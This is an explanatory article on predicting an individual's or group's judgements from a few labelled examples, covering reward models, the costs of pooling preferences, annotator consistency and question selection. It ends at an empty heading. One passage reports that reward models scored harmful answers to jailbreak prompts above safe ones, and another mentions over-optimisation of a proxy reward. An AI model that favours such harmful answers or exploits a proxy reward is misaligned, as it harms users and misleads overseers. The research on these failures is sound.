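# Aligning model judgements to one person or group from a few labelled examples

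## The task: a few labels, one target and an unchanged model

A person labels each of ten social media posts as offensive or acceptable. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, must then label the next thousand posts as that person would. Nobody retrains the model, so it has only the ten labels and what it already learned from other text. Researchers call this problem personalised alignment or perspectivist prediction, among other names ("alignment" means getting an AI system to behave as people want it to). The target can also be a group, such as the moderators of a forum, and the items can be chatbot answers instead of posts.

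The person's own labels matter because people often disagree about such posts. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a toxicity dataset in which, on average, over a third of annotators (the people who label examples) disagree with a verdict of "toxic", even after a correction for careless labelling. The paper's own system trains a neural network to predict each annotator's rating. Its mean absolute error on individual ratings was 0.62, against 1.05 for a model that predicts one aggregate rating for everybody, so individual judgement is at least partly predictable. But the network trains on a large dataset that includes the people whose ratings it predicts, and the person with ten labels is not in that dataset.

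### The task written out

Call the person or group whose judgements the system should reproduce the target. The target has judged *n* items, and these form the labelled set:

L = {(x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}

Each x is an item and each y is the target's label for it. In the opening case, n is ten, the items are posts, and y is either "offensive" or "acceptable". Given a new item x, the system returns a predicted label ŷ = f(x, L) or, more usefully, a probability for every possible label, P(y | x, L). The function f is the same for all targets, and only L differs between them.

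Other information could replace L. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared predictions made with no information about the rater, with demographic facts, with a short written description of the rater's values, and with examples of the rater's past ratings. On their four large datasets, the past ratings generally helped most, and demographics added little except in a survey of political opinions. They fine-tuned the predicting model on other raters beforehand, so the comparison measures how much usable information the examples hold, not how much of it an unchanged model would extract. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) uses demographics in a prompt that instructs a model to rate a post on behalf of an annotator described by a list of attributes. Two people with identical attributes get identical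 prompts, even if they would label the post differently.

Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe a competition in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. For one item, four annotators rated how close in meaning "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are, on a scale from −5 to 5. They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. Competitors predicted the spread of answers across the scale in one track and each annotator's own answer in the other. To score individual predictions on scales like this one, the organisers divided the distance between the predicted and actual answers by the scale's range, so a prediction of 2 for the annotator who answered 5 has an error of 3/10. For plain categories, they counted the share of wrong labels.

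They also supplied a crude baseline that always gives the most frequent label. If the person in the opening case finds nine posts in ten acceptable, this baseline is right 90% of the time without using the content of any post. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, one of the entries, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) placed ten of an annotator's past labels in a language model's prompt, and they conclude that this predicts annotator-specific labels effectively.

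Often a comparison is easier to give than a label. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One candidate answer suggests a polite apology with a new deadline; the other suggests saying that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it. Two candidate outputs with a record of which one the person prefers make a preference pair. In the pairwise form of the task the labelled set consists of such pairs, and the system must estimate, for two new candidates A and B, the probability that the target prefers A:

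P(A preferred to B | L)

*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) sets up the task this way, with a new user and a small sample of that user's choices. The usual score is pairwise accuracy, which *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) defines as the proportion of pairs in which the system scores the preferred answer above the other. Random guessing would get 50% on average.

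### What it means to leave the model unchanged

A language model uses the text so far to assign a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole answer. The model computes these probabilities using a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. In pre-training, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. For Llama 3, this text contained more than 15 trillion tokens, according to Zeng and colleagues. Fine-tuning means adjusting the weights further on a smaller, more specific dataset.

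A model can be fine-tuned for a single person. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) does this as a comparison. For each case, the experimenters run three optimisation steps on a scoring model using one user's few preference pairs, score the new pair, and then reset the weights. A service with a million users would have to store a million sets of weight changes or repeat the fine-tuning at each visit. In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) give these storage and computing demands as a reason for inference-time methods, which steer a model while it runs without changing its weights.

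"Without fine-tuning" means only that the language model's weights do not change for the user. Developers may still have trained a shared component on other people's data beforehand, as Kobalczyk's group did with a network that turns a few choices into a personal scoring function. Such a method requires little data from a new user, but developers must first have a dataset of many earlier users.

### Embeddings, and two ways to predict from them

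To predict a label for a new post from ten old ones, a system needs some measure of which old posts resemble it. The standard tool is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text or image. A neural network produces the list, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers long, and its training tends to place texts with related meanings close together. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings a and b by the angle between them:

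cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator divides out their lengths as vectors. The value runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction). With two-number embeddings, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. The network's training determines which inputs count as similar. A slur and a news report about that slur may have similar embeddings because they share a subject, but the person may find one offensive and the other fine.

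Given embeddings, a parametric method fits a fixed set of numbers to the labelled set, then uses those numbers to predict labels for new posts without referring back to the labelled set. The simplest example is a linear classifier, which computes w · e(x) + b, where e(x) is the embedding of post x, and labels the post "offensive" if the result is positive. Fitting means choosing w and b. With ten labelled posts and an embedding of a thousand numbers, there are nearly always infinitely many choices that get all ten labels right but give different predictions for new posts. The predictions therefore depend heavily on the rule for choosing among them. A common rule prefers small values of w.

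A non-parametric method keeps the ten posts and compares each new post with them. Nearest-neighbour prediction copies the label of the most similar stored post, or takes a vote among the few most similar. A variant uses all the stored labels, each with a kernel weight that grows with its post's similarity to the new one. When the person labels an eleventh post, the system only has to store it, whereas a parametric method has to fit again. Neither approach changes the language model, since the linear classifier's few numbers are separate from it.

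In-context learning, which puts the labelled examples in the model's prompt, does not fit this division well. Like a non-parametric method, it fits no parameters for the user and uses the examples each time it makes a prediction. But it makes those predictions with a network that has billions of fitted parameters, which already incline it towards certain judgements about what counts as offensive.

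### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

For preference pairs the common tool is a reward model, a model that gives an output a score r meant to reflect how much people prefer it. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into the probability of a choice:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 for A gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 about 0.95. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that each time a person compares A with B, they perceive the reward of each plus some random noise, and pick whichever looks larger. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the probability of picking A is the one given by the formula. The formula therefore allows for a person sometimes picking the option they generally like less.

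Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by maximising the sum of log P over all the pairs. These probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every reward changes none of them. A reward of 2.3 therefore means nothing on its own, and the data cannot determine a unique reward function unless someone fixes the score of a reference option. When the pairs come from many people, the result is a population-level reward model, and a disagreement between two people affects the fit in the same way as one person's inconsistent choices. A personal reward model also takes the user as an input. Xie and colleagues write it as r(x, y, u), for prompt x, answer y and user u.

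Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts by fitting a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. The language model then writes answers to many prompts, and the reward model scores each one. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one part of a longer series of training stages after pre-training. Every user gets the same weights, and so the same compromise between different people's preferences.

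### Changing a label, a ranking or a text

In the opening case, the prediction changes only the post's label. A filter shows or hides the post but doesn't alter its text. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) describes such a filter, which scores each incoming item and hides it if the score exceeds the user's own threshold.

A prediction can also be used to rerank existing candidates. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the top one. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives this as one use for a personal reward function. The language model's weights stay fixed, but the user can't get an answer better than the best of the N. If all of them are formal and the user likes casual answers, even a perfect ranking will put a formal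 answer first.

Changing the generated text itself is more ambitious. The system can put the person's examples in the prompt, or it can use reward-guided decoding, in which a reward model's score shifts the choice of each next token. Xie and colleagues class both as methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, and note that scoring during generation often adds a lot of computation.

Accurate label prediction does not guarantee good generated text. A reward model may rank 80% of existing pairs correctly, but a search for the highest-scoring answer tends to find answers whose scores are too high. Lambert discusses this problem as over-optimisation, in which optimising the reward heavily can make the output worse because the reward is at best a proxy for what people want.

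### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Predicting one person's judgements is only one way to respond to human disagreement. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define three ways a model can be pluralistic, or make room for differing values. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate all three with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets.

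The aim of Overton pluralism is for a model to present the range of reasonable views on a question. If asked about the streets, the model would give the case for a broad expansion, for an expansion with exemptions, and for keeping access as it is. Under the 2024 definition, an answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Somebody has to decide which answers qualify, and deciding badly produces false balance.

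Under steerable pluralism, a model faithfully follows a specified perspective, group or value. For example, if it were told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it would answer the question consistently from that priority. Formally, the model receives a query x and an attribute a, and its response must be consistent with a or follow from it. A response that merely changes when a changes may not meet this requirement, because it could rest on a stereotype.

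Under distributional pluralism, if a hypothetical 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should give those answers in those proportions when asked many times.

The case of the person with ten labelled posts is closest to steerable pluralism. The attribute a is the labelled set, and the test is whether the new labels are faithful to it. Sorensen and colleagues call customisation an important application of steerable pluralism, but add that somebody must decide which attributes a model may be steered towards. The fit is imperfect, and Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation for individuals as a related but separate problem, because predicting one user accurately does not show that a system represents disagreement in a wider population.

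Conversely, a model can match the overall population and still be wrong about each group. In their example, two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps the two groups' probabilities reproduces the overall 50–50 split exactly but is badly wrong about both groups.

When the target is a group, whoever builds the system has to decide whether it should give the group's verdict or reproduce the members' spread of opinion. If seven of ten forum moderators would remove a post, a system that gives the verdict should answer "remove" every time, while one that reproduces the spread should answer "remove" seven times in ten.

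## What is lost when one reward model is trained on everyone

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question with a long explanation (A) or a short one (B). Of its users, 60% like long answers and choose A with probability 0.9 whenever they compare the two. The other 40% like short answers and choose A with probability 0.1. The developers pool all the choices without recording who made them, and fit one population-level reward model. The share of choices that go to A is

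0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a probability of 0.58 corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32, in favour of A. The gap should be ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, for a user who likes long answers and about −2.2 for a user who likes short ones. The fitted model therefore describes people who are close to indifferent, although everyone in this population has a strong preference.

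A system that always picks A matches 58% of the judgements: 90% for the users who like long answers and 10% for the rest. A system that picks each user's usual favourite matches 90%, and it can't match the other 10% because users sometimes depart from their own habits. More pooled data doesn't help, because a million choices would still split 58 to 42, just as they would if all users were alike and each chose A 58% of the time. Nobody could tell these two populations apart from the pooled records, even though 58% is the best possible score only when users are alike.

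The same averaging happens with any number of groups. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that the best-fitting single reward model predicts the probability Σ η(u) p(u), where p(u) is the probability that group u prefers A and η(u) is the share of the feedback that comes from group u. They then prove a lower bound on how far the pooled model's parameters lie from those that would fit group u alone:

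distance ≥ ε(1 − η(u)) / 4D

Here ε reflects how far the group's preferences differ from other people's, and D is a limit on the size of the model's input features. The bound is larger for a group that has unusual preferences or supplied little of the feedback. The paper's main theorem extends the bound to a language model trained against the pooled reward, and the paper calls this an impossibility result. It shows only that one reward cannot fit every group exactly. Experiments are needed to find out how much a group loses in practice.

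In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different tastes, and the researchers varied the ratio between the groups. With equal numbers, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. With two majority annotators for every minority one, its accuracy was 72.8% for the majority and 48.8% for the minority, about as good as random guessing. At ten to one, its accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42% for the minority. A developer who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss this drop, because on test data with the same ten-to-one mix it would be about 69%, the same as with equal groups.

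Pooling does worst when people have exactly opposite tastes. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this case with summaries of Reddit posts, labelled so that the majority always picks the longer summary and the minority the shorter one. One shared model got 58.9% of the choices right. The paper's personalised model, which trains a shared component on many users beforehand, got 92.8% right for users in its training data. Those figures are close to the 58% and 90% above, but the length rule is artificial, so they show how much accuracy pooling can lose, not how much it usually loses.

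### Three options and the Borda count

With more than two options, pooling can also rank first an option that would lose a majority vote. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effects of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's inputs, such as the identity of the person choosing. One of its examples amounts to ten people ranking three answers. Six rank them A > B > C, three rank them B > C > A, and one ranks them C > B > A. Six of the ten therefore prefer A to each of the other answers, but a reward model fitted to everyone's pairwise choices gives B the highest score.

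This happens because fitting implicitly applies the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. A gets 12 points, B gets 13 and C gets 5. Each option takes part in 20 comparisons (ten people, two rivals), so the average win rates are 0.60 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.25 for C.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores always put the options in Borda order. At the best fit, an option's predicted win probabilities against all its rivals add up to the same total as its observed win rates, with a small correction if the developers also penalise large scores. Raising an option's score raises all of its predicted probabilities, so an option with a higher total must have a higher score.

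In the example, the observed rates are 60% for A over B, 60% for A over C and 90% for B over C. No three scores can reproduce all three rates, because score gaps that give 60% for A over B and 90% for B over C together imply 93% for A over C. The best-fitting scores put B slightly ahead of A and predict that people choose A over B 46% of the time, rather than the observed 60%.

The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair is equally likely to come up. If the developers rarely asked anyone to compare B with C, A would rank first, so the ranking depends partly on which pairs they showed. B is a defensible choice if all ten people must get the same answer, since nobody ranks it last. But with a good prediction for each person, six people could get A, three could get B and one could get C.

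Pairwise choices also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Pooled choices therefore count against mentioning it, although the information could decide whether a poorer student can afford college. No better way to fit the comparisons solves this in general. If half the users gain 3 from a piece of information and half lose 1, the average effect is +1, but if half gain 1 and half lose 3, it is −1. In both cases, users split 50–50 when asked whether they want the information.

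Pooling also gives people a reason to lie. If two of the six people who like A best falsely ranked B last, B would drop to 11 points and A would win. With a purely personal system, someone who gave false labels would mostly spoil their own results.

### Two repairs that keep one shared model

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model output a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability of a choice becomes

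P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the long and short answers above, the fraction inside Φ has to be about 0.2. A small lead with a small spread gives that value, and so does a large lead with a large spread, so the model needs comparisons with other answers to settle which it is. Another version gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores.

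They tested both on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people judged some pairs of chatbot answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Because the prompt often gave away which criterion applied, they had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the other criterion. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They then ranked answers by the 1st percentile of the ten-score distribution, which is low for an answer that does very badly on one criterion, even if its average score is high. This reduced the rate to 13.4%, with accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model.

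The hidden context in that test was the criterion, but the method applies in the same way to differences between people. It is of limited use for the person with ten labelled posts. A wide spread flags posts that people are likely to disagree about, but it doesn't show which side this person would take. The spread may not even reflect disagreement between people, because the method also treats a person's own inconsistency as hidden context.

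Chakraborty and colleagues instead protect the worst-off group. They start with one reward model per group, without knowing which annotators belong to which group. They assign each annotator to the reward model that best explains that annotator's choices, refit each model on the annotators assigned to it, and repeat. With simulated annotators from two groups, every annotator was in the right group after the fourth round. They then use reinforcement learning to train a single language model for all users. At each step, they estimate the average reward each group gets from the current model and adjust the model's weights to raise the lowest average.

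MaxMin RLHF works best when one answer can satisfy both groups. In a small experiment with GPT-2 and film reviews, 80% of the feedback favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but wordy text, while MaxMin RLHF produced text that was both positive and short. No single answer can satisfy both groups when users are split between long and short explanations. If both groups value their preferred answer equally, MaxMin RLHF can do no better than choose between the two at random, which matches 50% of each group's judgements. Agreement then rises from 10% to 50% for the minority, but falls from 90% to 50% for the majority and from 58% to 50% overall.

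Deciding which group is worst off is also hard. Pairwise choices determine only the differences between scores within each group, so they give no common scale for comparing the groups' averages.

A larger experiment tested three pairs of groups, with GPT-4 comparing the trained models' answers to those of the original 7-billion-parameter model on 50 prompts. After ordinary RLHF with a ten-to-one mix, the trained model's answers won 45% to 46% of the time by the minority's standards, so training had made the model slightly worse for the minority. With MaxMin, the trained model's answers won 55% to 60% of the time. Fifty prompts is a small test, but the pattern was the same for all three pairs.

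### How much real people disagree: the PRISM dataset

All the groups in these experiments are artificial. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected feedback from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each participant filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a language model, and was then asked to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers. Two samples of participants roughly match the UK and US censuses on age, ethnicity and gender.

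A slider can record strength of preference, which pairwise choices can't, although two people may give different scores to the same strength of preference. In the survey, people mostly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings between 86 and 89. They agreed much less about whether a model should be aligned with their values, where the average was 54 and the standard deviation was 26.

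Kirk and colleagues also ranked the 21 models by how often participants preferred their answers. Mistral 7B, a small open model, ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among those from the US. Some of this difference is chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. No model came close to pleasing everyone. If US participants saw the most popular model's answer next to those of three random others, they would rate it highest about 45% of the time, compared with 25% if all four were equally good.

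These figures don't measure disagreement between people directly, because participants wrote their own prompts. A model that is good at recipes and bad at politics will get different ratings from two people with identical tastes if one asks about recipes and the other about politics. The researchers therefore looked for near-identical prompts from different people. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants all asked whether God exists. People's preferences still differed across these matched prompts, so the disagreement is real, but it is hard to tell how much of it reflects stable personal taste and how much comes from imprecise use of the rating slider. The disagreement is probably also larger than in everyday chatbot use, because the researchers steered people towards contentious subjects. The sample is also limited to English-speaking crowdworkers and skews white,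 Western and educated.

### The case for pooling

Pooling works better when people's tastes are alike but their choices are noisy. Suppose everyone chooses A over B with probability 0.7. Thousands of pooled choices show that A is the favourite, and a system that always picks A matches 70% of judgements. A system that copies a single choice by one person picks A only 70% of the time, so it matches 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of judgements. The table compares this case with the opposed groups from the start of the section.

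| Basis for the prediction | Opposed groups (60% choose A at 0.9, 40% at 0.1) | Everyone alike (all choose A at 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's pooled choices | 58% | 70% |
| One earlier choice by the same person | 82% | 58% |
| Majority of five earlier choices by the same person | 89% | 63% |

The table makes personal labels look more useful than they normally are, because it covers the case where the person has already judged this exact pair. Normally a system has to generalise from other items, which takes more labels. Chen and colleagues similarly object that fully separate personal models, which share no structure, need too many labels from each user. A system can also combine both sources, weighting a person's own labels against the pooled ones according to how much people differ.

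Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify conditions under which pooled scores rank answers by their average value to people. This happens if each person's reward for an answer is the population average plus a random deviation, and the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. The grant example does not meet these conditions, because one answer matters a great deal to some users and hardly at all to others.

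PRISM offers some support for large pools of raters. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting a random sample of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people choose one model for the whole population. Smaller samples were more likely to pick a model that people rated lower on average. But size didn't make up for a skewed sample. When only men chose, the chosen model tended to be worse for everyone else.

The most direct evidence for pooling comes from a search for individual tastes in the same data. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) fitted a new scoring rule to the embeddings of an existing, unchanged reward model. Each person's weights in the rule were a shared part plus a personal deviation. On PRISM, a person's own weights predicted their held-out choices no better than those of another person picked at random. The study also tested 200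 users of a second dataset, Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each. Removing all the personal deviations there changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Fitting a deviation for a new person from just five pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points compared with using the shared part alone.

A null result like this could mean that the method was too weak to find anything. To check, Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial preference in PRISM's embeddings. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method would have detected a strong preference of that form. They don't rule out weaker preferences, or tastes that these embeddings encode differently.

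The gain from personal labels also depends on which answers people compare. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) argue in *PersonalLLM* that existing datasets mostly contain pairs in which the majority would prefer the same answer. In their example, a user asks what to do in Italy, and one answer lists famous sights while the other recommends the Great Wall of China and insults the user. Choosing between those answers doesn't require a personal model. They collected eight answers from strong models to each of about 10,400 prompts and simulated 1,000 users, each a different weighted mix of ten reward models. A majority of these users preferred the same answer for only about half of the prompts. The users disagreed more on prompts with words such as "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than on those that began with "who", "when" or "where". The same pattern is plausible for people, but the simulated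 users won't necessarily disagree about the same things as people do.

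## Collecting the labelled examples: form, number and noise

The person who marked ten posts as offensive or acceptable could instead have scored each post from 1 to 5, or said which of two posts was worse. Each format records different information about the same opinions, but all are imperfect because people often judge the same item differently on another day.

### Labels, ratings and comparisons

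An absolute label such as "offensive" shows whether a post crosses the person's threshold. A filter needs this because it must either hide or show each post. But a mild insult and a death threat get the same label. A graded rating also shows how far the post is from the threshold. A pairwise choice shows only the order, since someone who finds post A worse than post B may object to both or to neither. Comparisons can therefore rank posts, but they can't determine where in the ranking a filter should start hiding them.

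The formats also differ in how many pairs of posts they rank. Ten ratings on a fine scale rank all 45 pairs among ten posts if there are no ties. Ten yes-or-no labels rank 25 pairs if five of the posts are offensive, but only 9 if one is. Ten pairwise choices rank ten pairs, plus any that follow from them (if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A should be worse than C).

People use rating scales differently, a problem that comparisons avoid. Suppose Ana rates three answers 70, 80 and 90 out of 100, and Ben rates the same three 20, 50 and 80. They agree on the order, but 80 is Ben's top score and Ana's middle one. A common correction subtracts each person's average and divides by their standard deviation, which turns both sets of ratings into −1.2, 0 and 1.2. This assumes that Ana and Ben differ only in how they use the scale. If Ben dislikes the first answer far more than Ana does,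 the correction erases that difference. It is also unreliable with few ratings, because someone who happened to see three bad answers looks like a harsh rater. A system needs to account for differences in scale use when it combines Ben's ratings with other people's, but it can leave his ratings as they are if it uses only those to predict his judgements.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses graded comparisons, which record how strongly a person prefers one answer to another. Participants saw two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one of which drew on stored information about them. They chose from "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same" and the two matching options for B.

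### How often people repeat their own judgements

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, 2023) had bilingual crowdworkers label 96 short texts as hateful or not, then label them again two to eight weeks later. The 22 people who passed every attention check gave the same label 74.5% of the time. Half of the texts were shown in the other language, English or German, in the second round, but people were no less consistent on those. Individual rates ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. The lowest rate is hard to explain, since random answering would give about 50%.

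Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) found almost the same overall figure, 74.2%, in experiments they added to *Consistency is Key* in 2025. Sixteen people labelled 50 items in each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. They were consistent on 74.4% of the items about offensive language. They did no better, at 72.6%, on the supposedly objective task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers had picked items that divided earlier annotators, so ordinary items would probably give higher figures. Some crowdworkers may also have been careless, and a person who labels posts for their own filter has more reason to pay attention.

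Pairs of these sixteen people agreed on 66.7% of labels, so a person's earlier label predicted their later label for the same item only 7.5 points better than another person's label did. On items like these, much of the apparent disagreement between people is inconsistency within each person.

Preferences between chatbot answers may be no steadier. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and compared 75 pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for the 46 pairs where they had first said "much better" and 58.6% for the 29 where they had said "slightly better". That difference is plausible, but with so few pairs it could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless dropped the "slightly better" pairs when they trained and tested their reward model.

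*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for ratings. Annotators scored the similarity of pairs of model outputs on a five-point scale, then rescored some pairs after a long delay with the order reversed. Every repeat score was within one point of the original. This is a lenient test, since two random scores on a five-point scale are within one point 52% of the time. Judging similarity is also a different task from judging which output is better.

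Pooled judgements are much more stable, because individuals' inconsistencies partly cancel out. In the hate speech study, the majority label was the same in both rounds for 88.4% of texts. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people like advertisements placed in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its ratings into random halves and estimated preferences from each. The split-half reliability was as high as 0.975, where 1 is perfect agreement. An average can be very stable even when individuals often change their minds, and the paper warns that this reliability is not a ceiling on how well a model can predict people.

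One shortcut would be to have a language model label the examples instead of the person. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged the same 50 research papers twice, and the model repeated its judgements more exactly than the people did. But the paper notes that a model can also repeat the same bias every time. Even perfectly consistent labels are no use for a personal filter if they don't match the person's views.

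Annotators sometimes change a label because their view has changed, not because they made an error. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to reflect on their own position as they labelled, and found that this led some of them towards a different view. The second label may then be the better guide, and a system that averages the two will be wrong about what the person now thinks.

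### The ceiling on measured accuracy

If a person repeats 85% of their yes-or-no labels when asked again, a system can predict their labels with at most 85% to 92% accuracy, depending on which items they are inconsistent about.

At one extreme, the person is equally inconsistent about every item. They have a usual answer for each one and give it with probability q. Two answers match if both are the usual one or neither is:

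q² + (1 − q)² = 0.85

This gives q ≈ 0.92, so a perfect system, which always predicts the usual answer, is right 92% of the time.

At the other extreme, the person is completely consistent about 70% of items and picks between two labels at random, with even odds, for the rest. They still repeat 85% of their labels (70% plus half of 30%), but a perfect system is now right only 85% of the time, because nobody can predict the random labels. Both calculations assume that the person's tastes stay the same and that they don't remember their first answers. If they do remember, they will seem more consistent than they are.

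By the same reasoning, the limit for the hate speech labels, which had a repeat rate of 74.5%, is between 74.5% and 85%. A system that scored 75% on such labels could be close to the limit or ten points below it. Few researchers collect the repeat labels that would narrow this range. When Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, they found only 56 relevant papers that reported how consistent annotators were with themselves.

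Noise also lowers the measured score of an imperfect system. If a system identifies the person's usual answer for 90% of items and the person gives that answer 92% of the time, the system's measured accuracy is about 83%.

The labelled set contains the same noise. When each label has a 92% chance of being the person's usual answer, all ten labels are typical only 43% of the time. Asking three times about each post and taking the majority would raise the chance that a label is typical from 92% to 98%, but it takes two extra answers per post. With only ten labels, it is usually better to have the person label new posts instead. Repeating a few items still makes sense in a study, because otherwise nobody can estimate the ceiling.

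### Choosing the next question

Random posts can make a poor labelled set. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) judged 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky against its rules and found 2.7% of them unsafe. At that rate, a set of ten random posts would include no unsafe posts 76% of the time. All ten would then be labelled "acceptable", and the system would learn almost nothing about what the person objects to.

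A common remedy is uncertainty sampling, in which the system requests a label for the item it is least certain about, usually the one with a predicted probability closest to 0.5. But the system may be uncertain because it hasn't yet learned how the person judges such items, or because the person would be unsure about the item too. The answer will help with other items only in the first case.

Expected information gain separates these two cases. It measures how much the answer to a question should reduce the system's uncertainty about what kind of user it is dealing with. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. For a choice that goes to A with probability p, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

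H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy of its answer minus the average entropy the answer would have if the system knew the user's type. Suppose there are two equally likely types of user, and the system can ask any of three questions.

| Chance of choosing A (type 1, type 2) | Entropy of the answer | Entropy if the type were known | Expected gain |
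|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

An answer of A to the first question raises the probability of type 1 from 0.5 to 0.9. The second question is useless because both types mostly choose A. The third is useless because both types choose at random. Uncertainty sampling would still rate the third as highly as the first, since the overall chance of A is 0.5 for both questions.

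Further questions add less information. After the user chooses A once, a second question like the first has an expected gain of only 0.21 bits. If the user chooses A again, the probability of type 1 rises to about 0.99, and if the user chooses B, it falls back to 0.5.

This method requires a list of user types and the probability that each type gives each answer, which normally have to come from earlier people's labels. If the new person fits none of the types, the questions will only distinguish between wrong descriptions. The questions that best tell people apart may also be the ones that individuals answer least consistently. In the hate speech study, the texts that people disagreed about tended to be the ones they labelled differently when asked again (a correlation of 0.62). The calculation accounts for this inconsistency if its probabilities are accurate.

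Selected questions also contain more borderline cases than ordinary posts do, so measuring a system's accuracy requires a separate random set. This can easily take more labels than making the predictions does. If the true accuracy is 80%, a test on 20 labels has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 4 points for a test on 100.

### Examples or written rules

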